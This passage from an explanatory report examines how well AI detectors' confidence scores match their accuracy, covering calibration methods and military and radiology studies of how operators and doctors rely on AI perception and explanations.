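Chan reports an apparently opposite result by Rovira and colleagues, who found that extra context improved performance when the task was demanding but not when it was easy. Both results could hold if operators have more reason to consult the information when decisions are harder but less time to read it when they are busier. An experiment that makes the task harder and busier at once cannot separate these two effects.

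One possible compromise is to let operators decide how much to see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined this option for the control of uninhabited vehicles. It could spare busy operators from reading explanations of routine advice. But Manzey's students mostly acted without checking when 90% of alarms were true, and operators who trust a good system may likewise not open its explanation on the rare occasion when it is wrong. A designer could instead have the console show the raw data automatically when two sensors disagree, so that operators see it even if they don't suspect an error.

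## Can an AI detector's confidence score be believed?

An operator with no time to open the raw data may still see a number beside the label, such as "mine 0.92". Neural networks, the software behind most current image recognition, attach a score like this to each detection. The operator can read 0.92 as a 92% chance that the object is a mine only if someone has checked the network's scores against known answers and found that they match how often its detections are correct. A match in one sea or season may not hold in another.

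### How a network produces its score

A network that classifies sonar contacts finishes by computing one number, called a logit, for each category it has learned. A larger logit means a closer resemblance to that category. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into scores:

score for one category = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all categories

Suppose the logits are 4 for a mine, 2 for a rock and 1 for a wreck. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the scores are 84%, 11% and 4%. These scores are positive and add up to 100%, apart from rounding, as they would for any three logits. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution but doesn't necessarily match the true one. The scores would still add up to 100% if the object were an anchor and the network had no category for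 anchors.

Training can push the scores too high. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score that the right answer received. A score of 84% for the right answer gives a penalty of 0.17, and a score of 99% gives 0.01. Once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the penalty by moving its scores closer to 100%, although it may be no more accurate on new images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation for the overconfidence it found in large networks, but does not claim to prove the cause. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

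Their 2017 finding does not hold for every newer design. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later work in which Minderer and colleagues found that recent models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in the 2017 image networks. A buyer therefore cannot know whether a detector is overconfident without testing it.

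### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Engineers test a network's confidence scores by running it on labelled cases it did not see in training. They group its predictions by score and work out what share of each group was right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

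Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 a score of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group holds half the cases, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

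That average might understate the error an operator experiences. The whole error lies in the detections scored 0.9, where the gap is 0.20, and those are the detections an operator is most likely to act on. Opposite errors can also cancel: if detections with the same score are right too often over sand and not often enough over rock, the measured gap can be zero. Even a perfectly calibrated detector tested on the same 200 cases would typically show an error of about 0.03 by chance, because 100 detections scored 0.9 seldom include exactly 90 correct ones.

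Most tests check only the score of the top category. Lane warns that this may not be enough where a less likely outcome would have severe consequences. If a display shows "missile 85%, airliner 15%", the crew needs the 15% to be accurate as well.

A detector has to be judged on how well it separates targets from non-targets as well as on its calibration. In the earlier minefield with 20 mines among 1,000 objects, a program that gave every object a 2% chance of being a mine would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding where to send a diver, since mines and rocks would all get the same score. *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates people's body positions from radar, similarly notes that a range wide enough to contain the true value as often as stated may still be too wide to act on.

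### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues popularised a simple repair, which engineers still use as a standard comparison:

1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect more labelled cases from the conditions in which the network will work.
3. Divide all the logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax.
4. Find the *T* that gives the lowest penalty on those labelled cases.
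5. Use that *T* for every new case.

A temperature of 2 halves the logits in the sonar example from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the scores become 63%, 23% and 14%. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so "mine" is still the top answer and temperature scaling doesn't affect the network's accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers the top score, and one below 1 raises it.

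The repair greatly reduced calibration error on ordinary photographs. The error fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories, and from 9.2% to 1.9% for a network that recognised 200 species of bird. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, fitted the quirks of the small labelled set and raised the first network's error to 25.5%.

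One temperature cannot correct every pattern, though. If each score for the 200 detections in the earlier example is treated as a yes-or-no judgement with a single logit, the best temperature is about 2.4, which turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54. The overall error falls from 0.10 to about 0.035, but the scores of 0.6, which had been right, are now too low. Isotonic regression avoids this by fitting a rising step function from old scores to new ones, but it needs enough labelled cases to place each step.

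### Missed objects and misplaced boxes

A classifier labels a whole picture, whereas an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. Engineers can check how many of the boxes scored 0.9 contain a real object, but this check leaves out any objects the detector missed, because they have no score.

Suppose a detector searches a field of 100 mines and reports ten objects, each with a score of 0.9, and nine are mines. Its calibration error is zero, even though it missed 91 mines. In a review partly funded by the UK's defence research laboratory, Lane describes a remedy by Conde and colleagues, who count every missed object as a false report with a score of 1. This would raise the error in the example from 0 to 0.90.

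When a detector reports nothing, an operator relying on that result wants to know the probability that the stretch of seabed is clear. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that object detectors don't supply this probability, so there is nothing to recalibrate. The paper tried to derive it from two detectors' existing scores. The resulting estimates could be made accurate for regions of one size, but they were about as wrong as before for other sizes.

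Whether a detector counts as calibrated also depends on how the measure treats the position of the box. A common rule counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. By that rule, a detector is calibrated at a score of 0.9 if 90% of the boxes with that score are correct. A location-aware measure also takes into account how closely the boxes overlap their objects. If the correct boxes overlap their objects by 60% on average, the gap between the score and the measured result is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.36. The same score cannot satisfy both measures, so an operator needs to know whether it reflects only the object's presence or also the accuracy of the box's position. This matters more for a vehicle steering past an obstacle, which needs the obstacle's position, than for a diver, who can search around a misplaced box.

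### Recent results for cameras, radar and sonar

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured how much these repairs help on a public set of driving scenes. They tested one detector that used several cameras and another that used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, then repeated the tests with simulated faults and bad weather. The table gives the calibration error for detection, averaged over object types and several score thresholds.

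| Repair | Camera, normal | Camera, degraded | LiDAR, normal | LiDAR, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| One temperature | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| One temperature per kind of object | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Isotonic regression per kind of object | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Adjusting all of the camera detector's confidence scores with a single temperature helped very little, unlike in the 2017 results. Driving scenes contain far more of some objects than others, and one correction for all of them suits none very well. Separate corrections for each type of object worked much better, but rare objects provide few examples for calculating theirs.

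Recalibrating a detector after training also seems sound in general. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared images, cites a systematic study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which well-designed corrections after training could outperform methods that build calibration into training.

Results for radar are more scattered. *MUSE* (2026) describes a network that senses its surroundings with millimetre-wave radar. Its confidence scores were too high on all four datasets tested, and temperature scaling cut the calibration error by 45% to 70%. The developers also let the network give a short list of labels when it was too uncertain to give just one. It gave a single label in 84.5% of cases and two or three in the rest. These lists would show an operator where to look more closely.

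Other methods have done worse on radar. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), isotonic regression improved the scores little or made them worse on MSTAR, a set of 3,671 radar images of the ground often used in target recognition research. A shortage of labelled images may partly explain the difference from the driving results, since isotonic regression has to estimate more from the data than temperature scaling does.

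Sonar data is similarly scarce. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) lists a set of 1,170 sidescan images for mine detection, whereas Guo and colleagues had 1.3 million training photographs for one test. If only 50 labelled detections fall in a band of scores and 35 are right, the true share of correct detections in that band could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) found few studies of uncertainty in neural networks for sonar. A navy that buys a sonar detector with confidence scores should therefore ask for the reliability diagram and the number of cases used to make it.

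### Why calibration fails when conditions change

A correction works only if a score means the same in later use as it did in the labelled cases. Like the reliability figures for older aids, it can fail simply because targets have become rarer. If half the labelled objects were mines, a calibrated score of 90% is nine times as likely for a mine as for another object. Where 20 objects in 1,000 are mines, the same score means a probability of only about 16%. Planners who know the local base rate can correct for this with arithmetic.

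This arithmetic cannot be done when the objects or their surroundings look different. Rocks in a new area may look more like mines than the old rocks did. A score of 90% would then no longer represent evidence of 9 to 1, and someone would have to check new cases to find out what it does represent. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this problem for radar, where networks tend to become overconfident as the echoes become less like those in training. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports a similar tendency in the cloud-covered parts of scenes, among methods that combine optical and radar images. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector in new conditions may be overconfident about some classes or sizes of object and underconfident about others.

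An older example comes from the US Air Force. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, about an experimental target-recognition program. (Air and Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried a summary on 13 December.) The program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right about 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

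If 90% was the average score, the calibration error was at least 0.65. An operator who believed the scores would have put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a detection being correct, when they were 3 to 1 against.

The report doesn't give the number of images or define a correct answer, so these figures are an official's rough summary rather than a measured result. Later accounts have also described the test differently. Military Times writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a test in which the program received data from a different sensor. The test shows how badly one experimental program performed with a new viewing angle, but not how today's detectors perform in the field.

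Recalibration would have helped only partly. Temperature scaling cannot lower a yes-or-no score below 50%. Another method could have lowered every score to 25%, which would have warned operators to look elsewhere. But if the original scores were all about the same, operators still could not have used them to tell which quarter of the detections to believe.

The program's own scores could not have revealed the problem either. Averaging a detector's scores is one way to estimate its accuracy without labelled cases, but in this test the average would presumably have been near 90%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation* lists the method's dependence on calibrated scores as a weakness.

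In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, isotonic regression fitted under normal conditions left more calibration error on degraded data, 7.4% instead of 3.0% for the camera detector and 7.1% instead of 1.9% for the LiDAR detector. It still removed about two-fifths of the uncorrected model's error on degraded camera data and two-thirds on degraded LiDAR data. They write that calibration after correction came close to that of the uncorrected model, which is fair for a single temperature with the camera but understates the benefit of isotonic regression.

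Their own method measures how closely each detection resembles the correct detections from training, and adjusts the score accordingly. On degraded data, its error was only slightly lower than isotonic regression's, at 7.2% for the camera and 6.9% for LiDAR. The improvement was larger when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

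Recalibrating on fresh labelled cases is a more direct but incomplete remedy. *VERDICT* (2026), on software that extracts information from documents, fitted a new temperature to 100 labelled items in each of eight unfamiliar settings. Calibration improved every time, but the remaining error ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, against 0.03 to 0.05 in familiar settings. Sonar may behave differently, but a minehunting unit could collect labelled cases by sending divers to check a sample of contacts, whereas an air-defence crew has few chances to collect them.

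Even when recalibration corrects a detector's confidence scores, it does not recover the objects that the detector no longer finds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws this conclusion from two earlier studies of road scenes. In one, a detector that moved to a new set of scenes erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but box placement still got worse. An operator could then see a list of detections with accurate scores and have no warning that objects were missing from it.

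Engineers who care most about misses can choose the alarm threshold to limit them directly. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee any particular miss rate. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) uses labelled cases to set a threshold that is statistically guaranteed to keep a chosen kind of error below a stated limit. This guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, so it can fail in fog.

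### Do people act differently on calibrated scores?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this on people without special training. In one experiment, 150 people saw a neural network's forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the network's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay, and could then change their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases, learned the real outcome after each one, and rated their trust in the system.

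Each participant saw one of five versions of the scores. Some saw the network's original scores, and others saw scores calibrated with isotonic regression, which reduced the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Two other versions stretched either the original or the calibrated scores. The fifth was a control with random outcomes.

Compared with the original scores, calibration alone made almost no difference to how much people trusted the scores or how closely their decisions followed them. This is consistent with other work that Nizri and colleagues review. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance but was not enough to improve joint decisions, partly because improvement also required people to know something the model did not.

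However, calibration had little to correct in this experiment, because the original scores were off by only six to nine percentage points on average. Nobody could notice such a gap from 20 outcomes. People might respond quite differently if calibration removed a gap as large as the Air Force's 65 points. The participants' ratings also had no serious consequences, although the loan officers could earn a small bonus.

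### Should a display exaggerate?

The stretched scores did change behaviour. Nizri and colleagues based them on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choices, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To compensate, the display raised high probabilities and lowered low ones. Under the paper's formula, a true 80% appears as about 94%, and a true 20% as about 13%.

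People's decisions followed the stretched, calibrated scores more closely than any other version. The difference was significant in every comparison except the one with the stretched but uncalibrated scores for loans. People's stated trust did not change.

Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and ratings but did not report whether participants with the stretched scores made more correct decisions, so they may have followed the scores more closely without deciding better. Stretching may also raise a correlation almost automatically, because widely spaced numbers stand out more against the random variation in people's ratings. This effect cannot explain the whole gain, since the control displayed similar numbers with random outcomes and produced a lower correlation, but it could explain some of it.

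Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 paper in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people's final answers became more accurate when an AI adviser appeared more confident than it should have been. The result held across several tasks.

Exaggerating the scores could work because people give good advice too little weight. In the dot experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have. Suppose targets and non-targets are equally common and an operator gives a score half its proper weight in log odds. If the display shows a true 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the operator will act as though the odds were 2 to 1. If it shows 94% instead, or about 16 to 1, the operator will act on the correct odds of 4 to 1. This change is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.5, which makes the scores more extreme, whereas the usual repair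 makes them less extreme.

Exaggerating the displayed confidence to offset operators' discounting misinforms anyone who takes the number at face value. An operator who believes a reading of 94% expects about one detection in 17 to be wrong, when one in five is. If the rules allow an irreversible action above 90%, the exaggeration alone can be enough to permit it. Some crew members discount the machine's confidence and others don't, so no single exaggeration suits them all. The number may also go to a commander, or to software that combines it with another sensor's data, and neither will adjust for the exaggeration as the designer assumed an operator would.

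Experience could also undo the benefit if operators learn that "94%" means about 80% and start to discount the figure further. Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting this. If the detector becomes overconfident in new conditions, the stretching will push its high scores even higher.

Exaggerating a confidence score can be defended if people predictably misuse the accurate one, on the grounds that the accurate score then misleads them too and that good decisions matter more than an accurate display. This argument is reasonable for a rain forecast but much weaker for a weapon crew, whose members need to know how often the system is wrong. Patriot crews went to war in 2003 without being told of a known classification fault, and deliberately inflating a score would withhold the same kind of information. A designer could instead keep the score accurate and display a recommended action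 beside it, with the threshold set by the harm that each kind of error would do. Operators might underuse that recommendation too, so it would need testing with them before anyone relied on it.

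## Do people rely on AI perception differently from older detection aids?

AI perception is software, usually a neural network, that finds or labels objects in images and other sensor data. People seem to rely on it much as they rely on a radar or sonar aid. They accept some of its errors, reject some of its correct answers, and depend on it more when they are less able to judge the evidence themselves. The differences researchers have found seem to come more from the errors AI makes and the way people see its output than from a special attitude to AI.

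The best measurements of reliance come from radiology. Radiologists see both the image and the machine's mark, and a biopsy or later follow-up usually shows whether the radiologist or the machine was right.

### What stays the same and what may differ

Like older detection aids, a neural network that marks tumours or tanks has a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a threshold that somebody chose. The chance that a mark is right also depends on how common targets are. Targets are rare in breast screening, as they are on a thinly mined seabed. Screening finds cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women.

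The errors may differ, because AI makes mistakes that a person would not. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported a comparison by Shahrvini and colleagues in which AI and radiologists each raised a false alarm on 10% of mammograms (X-rays of the breast), but only 13% of their false alarms overlapped. Independent errors would overlap by 5% to 10%, depending on how one counts, so these errors were nearly independent, which is favourable for combining two sources. The AI's extra marks often fell on harmless calcium deposits, which a radiologist can often dismiss. But errors that a person would not make are hard to predict, since an image that looks easy to a person may not be easy for the network.

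AI can also change while people are using it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study, records ten software updates in 20 months and three updates to the AI models. Radar software changes too, as Patriot's did after 2003, but a retrained network may gain and lose abilities in ways that its makers cannot list, so what users learned about the old version may be wrong. Performance can shift even without an update. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) applied one algorithm to images from three types of machine. Giving each type its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third.

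Users' impressions may be a poor guide to such changes. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the output of a simulated image detector. Some participants believed it was learning from their corrections, but this belief did not significantly affect their trust or how accurate they thought it was. Participants in every group thought the detector was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. Those who had to redraw its misplaced boxes trusted it less than those who only marked its answers right or wrong.

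A third possible difference is that a network can be right for months and then fail with a high confidence score, as the Air Force's target-recognition program did when its sensor changed. The last is that AI can now explain its output in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

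### Planted errors in mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how far wrong advice can mislead professionals. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

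| Radiologists' experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the 11 inexperienced participants among the 27 had an average of five months' practice reading mammograms, so the first row describes near-beginners.

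The less familiar result, in the last column, is that anyone who copied every AI rating would have been right 70% of the time, more often than two of the three groups were. Even when the AI was right, the radiologists gave a different rating about one time in five. Like the students who sorted coloured dots with a 93%-reliable aid, they followed much of the bad advice and also rejected a fair amount of the good advice.

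The experiment probably overstates how much harm the advice did. It compared images with correct ratings to different images with incorrect ones, and some of the latter may have been hard to rate even without advice. An incorrect rating may also be off by only one step, which is not the same as missing a cancer. And a clinic would soon stop using a system that was wrong 12 times in 40. However, other research suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy below its unaided level.

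### Reader studies since 2023

Later studies mostly agree that beginners are easier to mislead, but disagree about experts. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found young pathologists the most vulnerable. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the mark. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only a few readers at each level, the contrast with the 2023 experts may be due to chance, but the task also differed. An expert who can see that a bulge is just a branching artery has strong evidence that the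 AI's mark is wrong.

People can read a case correctly and still let a wrong AI estimate change their decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave wrong AI estimates to residents (doctors in specialist training). In 19.4% of the cases that they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A test that scores only whether operators label a contact correctly could miss cases where they then make the wrong decision by following the AI.

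Some radiologists judge AI more harshly than they judge colleagues. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial AI product, had already marked each case. One of the researchers works for the product's maker. The researchers randomised which first reader's marks appeared and whether the reviewer knew their source.

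Given an equally accurate first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from an AI as when it came from a human. Reviewers were better at correcting the AI, perhaps because they distrusted it or because its mistakes were easier to see. They rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps, which look more like cancer.

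Knowing the source also helped reviewers, who corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew it and in 13.6% when they did not. It does not seem to have made them more willing to overrule the AI in general, because they dismissed about as many of its correct cancer marks when they knew the source (seven) as when they didn't (six). They dismissed no cancer that a human first reader had marked.

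Despite this scrutiny, final decisions were correct less often after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%). The AI alone had a false-alarm rate of 28.5%, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. Across both arrangements, reviewers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Reviewers can check a false alarm by looking at the marked area, but they have to search the whole image to find a missed cancer.

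### Whole screening programmes

Reader studies show how individuals respond to planted or concentrated errors, while screening programmes show what happens when the AI is mostly right, targets are rare and other people check the result. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a panel discusses doubtful cases before anyone recalls the woman for more tests.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within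 two years of the last one. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44%, and that no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results by then.

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. ASSURE, which The ASCO Post reported, covered more than 579,000 women at American imaging centres.

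| Programme | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| MASAI | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| PRAIM | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PRAIM | Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| ASSURE | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| ASSURE | Women recalled per 1,000 | 111 | 106 |

The false-alarm rate in MASAI was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

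The other two programmes are weaker evidence. PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for images that it had already tagged as normal. The table's figures are adjusted for this; the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Both studies also had co-authors from companies with a commercial interest. PRAIM's worked for the maker of the AI, and ASSURE's worked for an imaging company.

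Better programme results do not show that individual readers resisted automation bias, and PRAIM may even have benefited from it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may have made readers less inclined to suspect cancer and so prevented some needless recalls. Readers did not always accept the tags, since they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group. The number of cancers that both the readers and the AI missed will be known only after follow-up.

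For the images its AI rated most suspicious, PRAIM showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious. This is safer because the alert cannot bias the radiologist's first judgement, and it needs attention only when that judgement differs from the AI's rating. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

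Panels can also give AI too little weight. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women that used AI as an additional reader. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels recalled 14.2% of the examinations that a radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those that only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had cancer. For every 1,000 flags, panels therefore found about five cancers in 142 recalls for radiologists and ten in 46 recalls for the AI. The 22% partly reflects stricter selection, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in more of them. But the AI's flags still led to twice as many cancers per flag, so the panels probably gave them too little weight relative to the radiologists'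 flags.

Rejecting most AI flags can also be right. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study, AI sent 1,345 extra cases to senior readers, who recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. The readers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, where they could see whether a mark had changed. A mark that has not changed in years is less worrying.

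Mammography also allows a rough comparison with an older aid, computer-aided detection, which came into wide use in the United States after regulators cleared it in the late 1990s. In a comment on the physician Eric Topol's newsletter, a co-author of a 2007 study recalled that early reader studies had suggested the aid improved accuracy, but that it was associated with worse performance in routine practice. The results for AI are nearly the reverse, alarming in experiments that plant errors and encouraging in screening programmes. Better software could explain this even if radiologists treat advice the same way as before, and the programmes also use AI differently. None of these studies gave the same readers an old aid and a new one with matched errors.

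### Do explanations help people reject wrong output?

A neural network's answer about an image is usually explained with a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the answer. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that heatmaps often highlight surgical staples or pen marks, which networks have learned to associate with disease. A doctor who notices that the highlighted "tumour" is a staple can discard the answer. But a heatmap over a plausible patch of tissue may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

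Tests of heatmaps, which highlight regions of an image, have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were incorrect, so the heatmap seems to have led some of them into error. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that factory workers checking for faulty products and radiologists checking for lung lesions performed better with a score and a heatmap than with the score alone. A defect on a circuit board may be easy to confirm once it is highlighted, which would explain part of the difference.

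Experts often do not accept the heatmap itself. Radiographers in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) disagreed with it 45.8% of the time.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent explanations more directly. The system in the study searched network traffic and flight data for cyberattacks on drones, so participants had no image to inspect. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not military operators. Each audited 20 alerts, and the system was wrong on six. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another could open charts explaining them, and the third could question a language model that drew on the same explanations.

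| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more accurate but less likely to reject the system's errors. Both effects would follow if the explanations mainly made people agree with the system more often, since it was right on 70% of the alerts and people who saw only its verdicts were right on 62%. Participants who could question the language model were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every verdict.

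Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers discouraged people from checking the evidence. However, the third row of the table is based on at most six alerts per person and 19 people per group, so the gap between 29% and 11% could be chance. The difference between seeing either explanation and seeing none is larger. The researchers also chose alerts for which the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, which removed a cue that people might otherwise have used.

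Telling users about a model's weaknesses did not work much better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could sharply change the AI's answer about the same lesion. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and a fifth group saw no examples.

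Only the warning about distortions had a reliable effect, and it was small. Compared with seeing no examples, the warning brought participants' ratings of individual cases closer to the AI's real performance on some measures. It did not significantly change their overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Which 15 cases people happened to see had a much larger effect. Participants rated their trust and estimated accuracy but made no diagnoses, so the experiment did not test whether the warning helps people reject wrong answers.

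Their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. That is unsurprising, since participants did not learn which predictions were correct.

### Does a more accurate aid make people less careful?

Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with variable ones, which suggests that good AI could make its users careless. Consistency is separate from accuracy, though. An aid that is right 80% of the time every day has the same average accuracy as one that alternates between 95% and 65%, but the回 second aid's bad days keep users aware that it can fail. A good AI detector may seem consistent for as long as conditions stay the same, leaving its users with little practice in catching errors when it first fails seriously. The review is older than today's image recognition, so applying it to AI is an inference, but Manzey's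 students also mostly stopped checking alarms when 90% of them were true.

Even if people catch a smaller share of a better aid's errors, they may make fewer errors in total, because there are fewer to catch:

wrong outputs followed = all outputs × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people follow

With invented figures for 10,000 outputs:

| Aid | Wrong outputs | Share of them followed | Wrong outputs followed |
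|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Rarely wrong | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The second aid in unfamiliar conditions | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |

Automation bias per error doubles from the first row to the second, but total errors fall by four-fifths. Bias can offset better accuracy only up to a point, because people can't follow more than 100% of wrong outputs. If they follow 40% of the first aid's errors, any aid that is wrong less than 40% as often will mislead them less in total, even if they follow every one of its errors.

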